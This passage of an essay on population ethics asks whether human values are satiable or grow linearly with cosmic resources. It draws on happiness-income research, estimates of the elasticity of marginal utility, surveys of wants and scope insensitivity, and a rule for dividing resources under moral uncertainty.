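| R | 1 in 10²² |
| √R | 1 in 100 billion |
| ln(1 + R) | 1.4% |
| R/(R + 0.1) | 91% |

Refusing the 10% gamble rules out the first three. It also means that any linear concern alongside a satiable one must be extremely small. If every further flourishing solar system added even a billionth as much value as the first, 10²² of them would be worth far more than the utopia, and the gamble would be far better. To refuse consistently, a person has to value each extra one at less than about a billionth of a trillionth of the first's value. Many people who prefer the guarantee would probably also say that another happy world is worth at least a little,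 but they can't consistently hold both views if each new world counts equally.

One reason to trust the intuition is that, as Forethought grants, it seems bizarre to prefer a slim chance of a better future to a guarantee of something extraordinarily good. Another is that extinction would come only after a delay. With ordinary lifespans, the gamble would not kill anyone now alive, so the preference for the guarantee can't simply be a fear of dying.

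The preference might still reflect only a moral rule against such gambles, in which case it doesn't imply a ceiling. Forethought therefore distinguishes what we should choose from what we should hope for. A cleaner test would be to imagine that nobody chooses and ask which prospect you would rather learn we face.

Forethought also questions whether we can judge such futures at all. People often respond weakly to scale when deciding how much to give to charity, and nobody can intuitively grasp 10²² stars. People also tend to imagine that the next attainable goal would give them nearly everything they want, and then want more once they reach it. A common-sense utopia may look close to perfect for the same reason.

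MacAskill argues largely from history. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs that often weren't obvious even to the victims, and today tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery. A future utopia could have equally serious flaws that its residents don't notice. Forethought models value as a product of several factors, so one very low factor makes the overall value low even if the others are high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

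This is a good reason to doubt that the utopia is close to ideal, but it has little bearing on whether more resources would improve it. If the utopia mistreats its digital minds, another galaxy run in the same way won't help. The historical argument supports high standards for how a society lives, which are compatible with a low ceiling. The case against the ceiling rests on scale insensitivity and on the theoretical problems of bounded views, such as how they treat background populations and suffering. MacAskill concludes that the intuition is mistaken.

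In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as barren or hollow. A total utilitarian can agree that a society of a hundred billion free and happy people would be wonderful, but disagrees with common sense about how much better 10²² such societies would be.

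## How welfare rises with income and consumption

A person-affecting view is satiable only if each person's welfare levels off as they get richer. Psychologists and economists have looked for signs of this, mostly by asking large numbers of people how happy they are and what they earn. The incomes they have studied cover a tiny part of the range that matters at cosmic scale, but there is hardly any other direct evidence of how welfare changes with income.

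### Does happiness stop rising?

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. Respondents rated their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). They also said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness the day before. Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income, well past $120,000 a year. Daily emotions improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

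Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, did not find a plateau. He asked 33,391 employed US adults, at random moments on their phones, how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across 1.7 million answers, happiness rose with the logarithm of income at almost the same rate above $80,000 (a slope of 0.110) as below it (0.109). Killingsworth suspected that the studies that found a plateau had missed this rise because they asked yes-or-no questions. In those studies, even the poorest group gave the best possible answer about positive feelings over 70% of the time, which left little room for richer people to score higher.

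Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to resolve the conflict, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the phone data, comparing people at the same rank of happiness within each income band. At the 15th percentile, where people are rather unhappy, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was not distinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed (1.33 and 1.21), and among the happiest people it became steeper. They suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and clinical depression. If so, the curve flattens because of the limits on what money can buy at present, and a new $200,000 cure for depression would presumably make it rise again.

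Even this smaller plateau may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the older study and fitted a separate line on each side of it, which allowed happiness to jump there. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data instead, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. Any flattening seemed to start above $200,000, where there are few data.

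*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* (2022) lists several studies, based on American and German surveys, that find no link between income and daily happiness. The evidence for the logarithmic pattern is stronger for people's overall judgements of their lives. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) used algorithms that can fit a curve of any shape to German, British and Gallup data, and the resulting curves were close to logarithmic.

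### What a logarithm means in dollars

If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling of income adds the same amount. In the phone data, the median person with a household income of $250,000 is about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person with $15,000. That gap is about four doublings, or 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much happiness as going from $100,000 to $200,000, or from $200,000 to $400,000. An extra dollar adds ten times as much happiness for someone with $25,000 as for someone with $250,000.

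Kahneman and Deaton relate this to Weber's law, the finding that people perceive changes in light, sound and other stimuli in proportion to the existing level. A $100 raise means much more to someone on the minimum wage than to a financial executive, but doubling their incomes may mean about the same to both. They warn that a graph of well-being against income in plain dollars always bends sharply, and that readers have often mistaken the bend for a plateau.

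These effects are small. Killingsworth and colleagues note that a fourfold difference in income affects daily emotions about as much as a weekend does, and less than a third as much as a headache. However, satiability depends on the shape of the curve, not its height.

### The very rich

Ordinary surveys include few rich people. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues report in *The Happiness of Millionaires* that fewer than 1% of respondents in the large German panel had incomes above $120,000. In 2024, Killingsworth therefore compared his phone sample with wealthy people other researchers had already surveyed. The wealthy group numbered about 2,200, according to Money's *Rich People Really Are Happier Than the Rest of Us*, and included millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes list of the richest Americans.

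BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale. People with incomes of $15,000 to $30,000 scored just above 4, people with about $100,000 scored 4.6, and the wealthy groups scored between 5.5 and 6. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that the gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and people on low incomes.

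The jump is larger than a logarithmic curve predicts. CBS News puts the assets of one wealthy group at $3 million to $7.9 million. At a 4% yield, $5 million provides $200,000 a year, one doubling above $100,000. Each doubling between the low earners and $100,000 added about 0.2 points, so the curve predicts a score of about 4.8 for someone living on that $200,000. Wealth may bring a security that income doesn't, or people who become millionaires may differ in other ways. Killingsworth told CBS News that how wealth and income combine is an open question, and that it is "hard to say" whether happiness levels off at some higher point.

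### How fast a dollar loses its value

Economists describe the bend in the curve with the elasticity of marginal utility, η. If consumption rises by 1%, the welfare gained from one more dollar falls by η%. At η = 1, the logarithmic case, an extra dollar adds a tenth as much welfare for someone who consumes ten times as much. At η = 1.5, it adds about a thirtieth as much.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The marginal utility of income*, estimated η from six surveys of happiness that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They treated people's answers as a measure of welfare and found the η that best fitted its relationship with income. Estimates from the individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. Correcting for the way people use the answer scale lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

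Other methods infer η from what people do. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) applies four of these to British data and adds an estimate by Layard and colleagues based on happiness data.

| Method | What it uses | Estimate of η | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | Life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.32 | 0.17 |
| Equal sacrifice | Recent income tax rates | 1.52 | 0.05 |
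| Equal sacrifice | Income tax rates since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| Saving | Response of spending growth to interest rates | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Insurance | Demand for cover at a given mark-up | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Food | Response of food purchases to income and prices | 3.57 | 2.19 |

The equal-sacrifice method assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone loses the same amount of welfare. If η is 1, everyone pays the same percentage. If η is 1.5 and someone with £20,000 pays 10%, someone with £100,000 has to pay about 20%. Progressive taxes therefore imply an η above 1. But governments also consider votes and incentives to work when they set taxes, so the resulting estimates of η may reflect politics more than welfare.

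The saving method relies on people's dislike of uneven consumption. The higher η is, the less willing they are to cut spending now to spend more later, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates raises their planned spending growth by 1/η percentage points. The insurance method uses how much people pay to avoid risk. Someone for whom a dollar matters far more after a loss will buy insurance even when the premium is well above the average payout.

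Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate is 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. This precision is somewhat misleading, because the recent tax data's small standard error gives them about 85% of the weight. Without them, the estimate is 1.60, with an interval of 1.38 to 1.82, which still excludes 1.

Other economists have arrived at lower figures. Groom and Maddison cite a 1995 review by David Pearce and David Ulph, whose best guess was 0.83, and a survey of over 200 experts on discounting, whose median answer was 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials follow when they compare present and future benefits, also uses 1. Freeman and Groom's (2026) independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, presents its main results on catastrophic risk for a value of 1.25.

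### Why the difference between 0.8 and 1.26 matters so much

Raising η from 1 to 1.5 would have an important but not dramatic effect on public policy. Groom and Maddison calculate that it would raise the Treasury's discount rate from 3.5% to 4.5%. The difference matters more for someone who might one day own a galaxy, because welfare can rise without limit when η is 1 but has a ceiling when η is 1.5.

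With a constant η, the welfare from consumption c is

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

or ln(c) if η = 1. Take a person's present consumption as 1 and multiply it by X. The gain in welfare is

(X^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η).

If η is above 1, X^(1−η) shrinks toward zero as X grows, so the gain stays below 1/(η − 1). If η is 1 or less, the gain grows without limit.

Now compare a million-fold rise in consumption with a 10²²-fold rise, which is the ratio between one star and all the stars within reach.

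- At η = 1.26, the million-fold rise adds (1 − 10^(−1.56))/0.26, or 3.74. The larger rise adds 3.85, which is practically the ceiling. The smaller rise gives 97% of the larger one's gain.
- At η = 1, the gains are in proportion to the number of zeros. The share is 6/22, or 27%.
- At η = 0.8, the share is (10^1.2 − 1)/(10^4.4 − 1), or about 0.06%.

The table adds other values of η, and the consumption that would bring someone halfway from their present welfare to the ceiling.

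| η | Source of the value | Halfway to the ceiling at | Share of the 10²²-fold gain from a million-fold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Close to Pearce and Ulph's 0.83 | No ceiling | 0.06% |
| 0.95 | For illustration | No ceiling | 8.6% |
| 1 | HM Treasury | No ceiling | 27% |
| 1.05 | For illustration | 1 million times present consumption | 54% |
| 1.19 | Layard and colleagues, lowest survey | 38 times | 93% |
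| 1.26 | Layard and colleagues, combined | 14 times | 97% |
| 1.53 | Groom and Maddison, pooled | 3.7 times | 99.9% |

The last column also gives break-even odds. Suppose a self-interested person can either take a certain million-fold rise in consumption or gamble on a 10²²-fold rise, keeping their present consumption if the gamble fails. At η = 1.26 they should gamble only if the chance of winning is above 97%, but at η = 0.8 a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

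Most published estimates are in the lower rows, where individual welfare is clearly satiable. At η = 1.26, an American household with the 2008 average income of about $71,500 would need roughly $1 million a year to get halfway from its current welfare to the ceiling.

The happiness data fit these rows less well than the estimate by Layard and colleagues suggests. If η were 1.26, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income would fall by about 30% for every fourfold rise in income, but Killingsworth found the same slope on both sides of $80,000. His data on the wealthy are even harder to reconcile with that value. If a typical low income is $22,500 and a middle one is $75,000, then with an η of 1.26 even infinite income would put someone only 2.7 times as far above middle earners in happiness as middle earners are above the poor. The wealthy groups were already nearly three times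 as far above middle earners. If money alone explained that gap, η would have to be lower, but Killingsworth thinks money alone is unlikely to make such a big difference for most people.

### From four doublings to seventy-three

A 10²²-fold rise is about 73 doublings, while the range from $15,000 to $250,000 covers four. Suppose three curves all rise by five points over that range, as median happiness does in the phone data.

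| η | Income at which happiness has risen by half of the five points | Further rise if $250,000 grows 10²²-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | $74,000 | About 290,000 points |
| 1 | $61,000 | 90 points |
| 1.26 | $48,000 | 4.6 points |

Between $15,000 and $250,000, the other two curves stay within half a point of the logarithmic one. A very large survey might tell them apart, but small errors in how people report their income or feelings could easily reverse the result.

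η also doesn't have to be the same at every income. Suppose that welfare is the sum of two parts, one with η = 1.26 and the other with η = 0.8 and a thousandth of the weight. If $15,000 counts as 1 unit of consumption, the second part provides about 0.2% of the gain between $15,000 and $250,000, which no survey would detect. After consumption rises 10²²-fold, it provides about 97% of the gain. Some small pleasure that money keeps buying could therefore make a person insatiable without being detectable in present data.

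A different problem is that answer scales have a maximum. On the logarithmic curve, someone with $100,000 a year and a score of 70 would reach 100 at about $2 trillion a year, and no answer could record any further improvement. People presumably decide what counts as "very good" by thinking of lives they know about. Their answers must eventually level off even if their welfare doesn't, and if answers already cluster near the top, estimates of η from happiness surveys will be too high.

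The link between income and happiness may also be only partly causal. The correlation in the phone data is just 0.09, and some people may earn more because they are cheerful or healthy. Killingsworth found that most of the link remained after he controlled for age, gender, marriage and education. Lottery winners provide a better test because they get their money by chance, and Donnelly and colleagues note that the effects on their happiness seem to be small. If money caused the same fraction of the observed rise in happiness at every income, η would be unaffected, since only the height of the curve would change. But if that fraction were smaller among the rich, for example because optimism helps people make a fortune, the true curve would flatten sooner than the data suggest.

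Some of the benefit of a high income may come from having more than other people, and that part disappears if everyone gets richer together. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), a study of 33 European countries, cites Richard Easterlin's observation that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours. However, Kahneman and Deaton point out that average life evaluation across countries rises linearly with the logarithm of national income, so comparison within a country is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

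All of this evidence comes from people with ordinary brains and lifespans, who spend money on things like houses, holidays and medical care. Nobody in these surveys could buy an extra century of life or a greater capacity for joy. The estimates are good evidence that a person living much as we do would soon run out of ways to benefit from more money, but they give little guidance about how much someone could benefit from a galaxy's resources and the technology to alter their own mind.

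### Richer people or more people

Total utilitarians value resources linearly even if η is well above 1. This follows from how they would divide a stock of resources R.

1. Let c₀ be the consumption at which a life is neither good nor bad, and measure welfare so that u(c₀) = 0.
2. If n people share R equally, each consumes c = R/n, and total welfare is n × u(c).
3. Since n = R/c, the total equals R × u(c)/c.
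4. The best standard of living is the one that makes u(c)/c as large as possible. It doesn't depend on R, so when R doubles, the utilitarians keep the same standard of living and support twice as many people.

The best standard works out at c₀ × η^(1/(η−1)), which is 2.4 times the neutral level at η = 1.26. In the logarithmic case it is 2.7 times, and at η = 0.8 about 3 times. (If each new person also had a fixed cost, such as an upbringing, the best standard would be higher, but it still wouldn't depend on R.)

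Suppose 10 billion people start at this standard, with η = 1.26. The table compares two ways of using a larger stock, with their starting total set to 1.

| Stock of resources | Total welfare if the same 10 billion share it | Total welfare if the population grows with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 4.7 | 1 million |
| 10²² times | 4.8 | 10²² |

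With five times the resources, 50 billion people at the original standard of living have more total welfare than 10 billion people could have, however rich they became. A high η therefore makes a fixed group of people easy to satisfy, but it gives total utilitarians a stronger reason to spend new resources on new people. Many will find this unattractive, since total utilitarians would keep everyone's consumption at two or three times the neutral level even if they had the resources of whole galaxies.

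The same arithmetic applies to one person who can buy extra years of life, if each year's welfare adds fully to lifetime welfare. With η = 1.26, five lifetimes at that modest standard contain more welfare than one lifetime of unlimited wealth. A self-interested person whose yearly welfare is bounded could still want twice as many resources to live twice as long.

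## What people want when they have more

People can want things that don't make them better off. A collector may want a ten-thousandth stamp that will bring no extra pleasure. People can also benefit from things they never sought, as a lonely person may benefit from company. (Some theories rule out this gap by defining welfare as getting what you want.) The happiness data suggest how much people gain from being richer, but someone whose happiness levelled off at $200,000 a year could still spend a lifetime pursuing a galaxy. People's wants determine what they will try to get and what they would accept in a bargain.

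### How much money for an ideal life?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that people might hold back from naming a large sum because they think of the long hours, risky investments or crimes needed to get it. The two psychologists therefore had participants choose among imaginary lotteries with equal odds. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

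Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% of people chose the top prize. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

These answers are strange because, with equal odds, anyone who gains at all from more money should choose the top prize. Suppose someone's curve is R/(R + k) with k at $1 million. Then $10 million gives them 91% of the maximum, but $100 billion is still better. People who chose $10 million must have thought that more would add nothing or would do harm, perhaps by attracting envy or danger, or else they answered a slightly different question, about how much they would need. Either way, the extra billions apparently mattered little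 to them, which is enough to make their preferences satiable.

Economics textbooks use "insatiable" in a weaker sense, to describe people who always want at least a little more. Someone with the curve R/(R + k) is insatiable in that sense, but would give up nearly all the galaxies for a small favour.

The question also has limits as a guide to what people would want from the resources of a galaxy:

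- People who would be content with $200 billion and people who want the whole universe both have to choose the top prize.
- As in the happiness surveys, money could buy only what is now on sale.
- The question is about one's own life. Someone who needs only $10 million may still want every disease cured. Bain reports that those with unlimited wants were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values.

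Meeting even the modest answers for everyone would take far more wealth than exists today. Giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would take $80 quadrillion, or 200 times the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion. Wealth would have to double fewer than eight times to reach that level, which is little growth on a cosmic scale.

Some economists responded that earlier work by Richard Easterlin had shown that wants are insatiable. Easterlin used an American survey, run from 1975 to 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as incomes rose, people acquired more of the goods but still wanted about two more than they had. Bain gives his side of the dispute in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*.

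In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer of them. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything people might want. This is a fair objection, since someone who owned all ten could not report wanting a yacht. Bain replies that the same flaw affects Easterlin's conclusion, and that only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so wants seem to depend partly on circumstances.

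Lindahl (2022) welcomed the lottery results in a commentary, *Limited and unlimited wants examined*. But the same two psychologists did the reanalysis and used different questions, so it isn't an independent replication. A repeat of the lottery study that let people imagine buying longer lives or better minds would be more relevant to the distant future.

### Keynes's two kinds of need

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected that most people would eventually have all they wanted for themselves. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four to eight times within a century. If there were no major wars and not much population growth, the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly over. People might still share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, mainly because they would need some work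 to be contented.

Keynes divided needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever anyone else has. He thought people might soon meet these so fully that they would prefer to spend their energy on other things. People feel relative needs only if meeting them puts them above others. Keynes wrote that these may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

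People value positional goods, such as the biggest house in the street, for how they compare with what others have. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

Suppose two such rivals, Ada and Ben, each care only about their share of the installations. If Ada has R installations and Ben has b, her score is R/(R + b). This is the satiable curve again, with b as the saturation point.

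| Ada's installations | Ben's installations | Ada's score | Ben's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% |

Ada can nearly reach her maximum score if Ben adds no more installations. But their scores always add up to 100%, so no amount of resources can bring both above 50%. After competing, they have 160 more installations between them and are no more satisfied than before.

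But rivals like these would be as content with one galaxy each as with ten billion, so they could agree to a limit and leave the rest to others. The agreement would have to be enforceable, since each could gain by breaking it, and they couldn't reach one if either insisted on being ahead.

Some of the unlimited wants in the lottery study may be wants for more than other people have. People who chose the top prize cared more about power and success, and were more common in countries that accept large differences in power. These are only correlations, and Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* mentions China as an exception, where few people had unlimited wants even though inequality is widely accepted.

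Keynes also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people's sake after it had stopped being reasonable for one's own.

### Do moral wants grow with the numbers?

The best-known evidence that people don't want twice as much help for twice as many comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon had hired the researchers after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected a legal dispute over the damage. They asked people at two shopping malls how much their household would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets, to prevent birds from dying in them. The birds were ducks and other migratory waterfowl, though writers often describe the study as being about seabirds. Each person read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

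| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The differences were not statistically significant. If each bird were worth the same, a household that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds should pay $8,000 for 200,000, or at least as much as it could afford. If the answers instead followed a satiable curve, R/(R + k), the averages of $80 and $88 would imply a k of about 200 birds. The first 200 birds would then matter as much as all the others combined, which hardly anyone would defend.

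Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collect 13 explanations for results like this. One is that people really do value each additional unit less. In a study of giant panda conservation, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares but almost nothing for another hectare after the first 200. In other explanations, the question doesn't measure what researchers intend. People may be paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, or may doubt that a larger programme would work. They may also think in proportions, and the bird survey gave relative as well as absolute numbers.

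Later studies have often found more sensitivity to numbers. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson pointed to more than 30 independent tests in reply to critics who said that few existed. Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians how much extra tax they would pay each year to prevent an oil spill around the Lofoten islands. The average rose from 1,086 kroner for a small spill to 1,869 for a very large one.

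Between those two sizes, each 1% increase in the length of polluted coast raised the payment by about 0.27%, or by 0.41% when Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for how likely people thought each spill was. If people valued every kilometre equally, the payment would rise by about 1%, as long as the sums were too small to strain a household's budget. The Norwegians' payments rose with the amount of damage, but much less than proportionally.

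### Judging whole populations

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked more directly about numbers of lives in *Population ethical intuitions*, which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one.

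These participants did not, on average, share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. They also showed no sign of the procreation asymmetry, since the two scores are almost equally far from 4. Anyone who values resources as total utilitarians do must think extra happy people make the world better, but the result doesn't show that the participants had linear values. Researchers could test that by asking whether going from one to two billion happy people is as great an improvement as going from 100 to 101 billion.

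In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, participants compared a population of 10 billion people with one of "many more". Only 46% thought the larger population better when everyone had an excellent life, and 35% when everyone had a good one. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Concerns about overpopulation probably influenced some of the answers.

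Caviola and colleagues also asked what share of a population must be happy for its world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 75% when happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, and 62% when both were mild and equally intense. At 75%, it takes three happy people to offset one miserable person. Giving misery this extra weight changes the slope of a value curve, but the curve can still be a straight line. If 10% of n people are miserable and the rest are happy, the world is worth 0.9n − 3 × 0.1n, or 0.6n, which still doubles when n doubles.

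Giving misery more weight can mean that extra resources make things worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which people said they would push a button to create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. At that weight, the same world is worth 0.9n − 100 × 0.1n = −9.1n, so each extra galaxy like it lowers the total value.

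In studies by Caviola and colleagues, participants cared about both total and average happiness when comparing populations that differed in size and happiness. Some of their judgements were hard to defend. For example, they thought that adding suffering people to an even more miserable world improved it, because the average went up. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

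David Reinstein summarises two critical evaluations of the experiments for The Unjournal, which commissions expert reviews of research. Stijn Bruers suspects that the wording of the 75% question produced the apparent extra weight on suffering. People might want a clear margin before calling a world positive, and the same margin before calling it negative. The other evaluator, who is anonymous, notes that fewer than half of the participants in one experiment recognised that two populations had the same total happiness, and objects to averaging people's answers and presenting the result as what "people believe". In the experiment with equally intense feelings, for example, the average answer was 62%, but 37% of participants weighed happiness and suffering equally, needing only 50% or 51% of the population to be happy.

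### Satiable values or mistakes?

People who ignore numbers may have satiable values, or they may be making a mistake they would want to correct. One way to tell is to see whether they change their answers once they notice the numbers.

People often give more weight to totals when they think a choice over. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, but this preference weakened on reflection. Their own participants shifted toward totals in the same way. In the bird study, each person saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. Much of the insensitivity to numbers therefore looks like error by people's own standards.

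People can correct the error without becoming total utilitarians. The solar-system group can agree that 200,000 birds matter about a hundred times as much as 2,000, because its curve is almost straight at that scale.

The surveys add to the doubts about the common-sense utopia argument. People who hardly distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000 might well prefer the guaranteed utopia regardless of their considered values.

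Moorhouse and MacAskill think that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI might make people much more likely to adopt linear values, but they expect many people to ignore the results. They suspect that the most common attitude today would be to dismiss reflection on what is good as senseless, to assume it would hardly change one's views, or to see one's idealised self as undesirably alien.

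### Where the extra money goes

People's priorities could change even if their values stayed the same. Forethought argues that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their resources on whatever they want that loses value most slowly as they get more of it.

Suppose Clara divides her income between herself and good causes, and measures both in units of $50,000 a year. Spending c on herself is worth ln(c) to her, and giving away g is worth g/1,000. The next unit she spends on herself adds 1/c, while the next unit she gives adds 1/1,000. She therefore spends her whole income on herself up to 1,000 units, and gives away the rest.

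Her brother Daniel also cares a little about good causes, but with diminishing returns. Giving away g is worth 2√g/1,000 to him, so the next unit adds 1/(1,000√g).

| Income in units of $50,000 | Share Clara gives away | Share Daniel gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 38% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999% | 97% |

Clara behaves exactly like someone with no altruism at any income up to $50 million a year. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI could make decision-makers millions or billions of times richer than people today. At that level of wealth, someone with even a faint linear concern would spend almost everything on it.

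Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* also gives evidence against expecting greater wealth to make people generous. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that wealth earns $800 billion a year, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill adds that this fraction is barely larger than what the middle class gives.

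Someone with $10 billion would earn 10,000 of Clara's units a year, and Clara would give away 90% of that. Most billionaires evidently don't share her preferences, or aren't acting on them yet. They presumably reinvest much of what they don't give, and a patient altruist might do the same to give more later. Altruism a thousandth as strong as Clara's also wouldn't show yet, because it would affect a person's spending only above $50 billion a year. The 6% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that great wealth soon makes people generous, but it is weak evidence about how people a million times richer would behave.

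The slowest-diminishing want may not be altruistic at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill see nothing incoherent in selfish wants that are linear in resources. Someone might want:

- 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years;
- 2,000 identical, blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000;
- more and more galaxies, as a collector wants stamps;
- more and more shrines to their own image, even knowing that these benefit nobody.

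Gustafsson and Kosonen argued that extra copies of a person could be good for the original, but someone can want each additional copy as much as the last even if that argument is wrong.

Someone who values years of bliss linearly should give up a guaranteed 1,000 years for a 51% chance of 2,000. Many people who like the idea of endless bliss would probably refuse, which would mean their utility curve is concave.

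Where people do have several linear wants, a small difference in strength can determine which one gets all the extra resources. Suppose Clara also likes owning galaxies, and spending h on them is worth h/900 to her, which makes this desire only 11% stronger than her altruism. The next unit spent on galaxies always adds more than the next unit given away. Once she is spending 900 units on herself, she puts everything else into galaxies and gives nothing to good causes, however rich she becomes.

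Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that abundance will probably increase the share of resources that people use altruistically, but they see no strong reason to expect people to use most resources that way. They guess that altruists of the relevant kind are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is such an altruist, then on that guess so is one in 100 people with roughly linear preferences, and the other 99% want the extra resources for something else.

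## Dividing resources between satiable and insatiable values

Clara spent her income on herself until the next unit would have added more value if she gave it away. People who are unsure which values are right can divide resources in the same way. They allocate each unit to the hypothesis under which it adds the most value, after multiplying that value by their credence in the hypothesis (how likely they think it is to be right). Either the last unit allocated to each hypothesis adds the same weighted value, or one hypothesis receives everything. This rule maximizes expected value as long as no value curve gets steeper as resources grow.

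### Credence and the square root

Suppose someone has credence p in the solar-system group's satiable values and 1 − p in the happy-lives group's linear values. Each hypothesis is scored from 0 if it gets no resources to 1 if it gets all of them. Other ways of scaling the two can give very different answers. Let x be the share of resources that goes to the satiable hypothesis, and let k be its saturation point, also as a share of the total. To keep the numbers round, we set k to one star system, or 10⁻²² of the total, instead of the tenth of a solar system used earlier.

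1. Expected value is very nearly p × x/(x + k) + (1 − p) × (1 − x).
2. Raising x slightly adds pk/(x + k)² per unit under the satiable hypothesis and costs 1 − p under the linear one.
3. The two are equal when x = √(pk/(1 − p)) − k. The final k is negligible unless p is extremely small.

At p = 0.5, x is 10⁻¹¹. That is 10¹¹ stars, roughly a galaxy's worth.

| Credence in the satiable hypothesis | Stars it gets | Its shortfall from the maximum | The linear hypothesis's shortfall |
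| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 100 million | 1 part in 100 million | 1 part in 100 trillion |
| 0.1% | 3 billion | 3 parts in 10 billion | 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 100 billion | 1 part in 100 billion | 1 part in 100 billion |
| 99.9% | 3 trillion | 3 parts in 10 trillion | 3 parts in 10 billion |

In every row, the division achieves nearly all the value possible under both hypotheses. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the solar-system group is right should still reserve only about six galaxies for its values and use the other 20 billion for happy lives. Either hypothesis receives no resources only if its credence is below about one in 10²².

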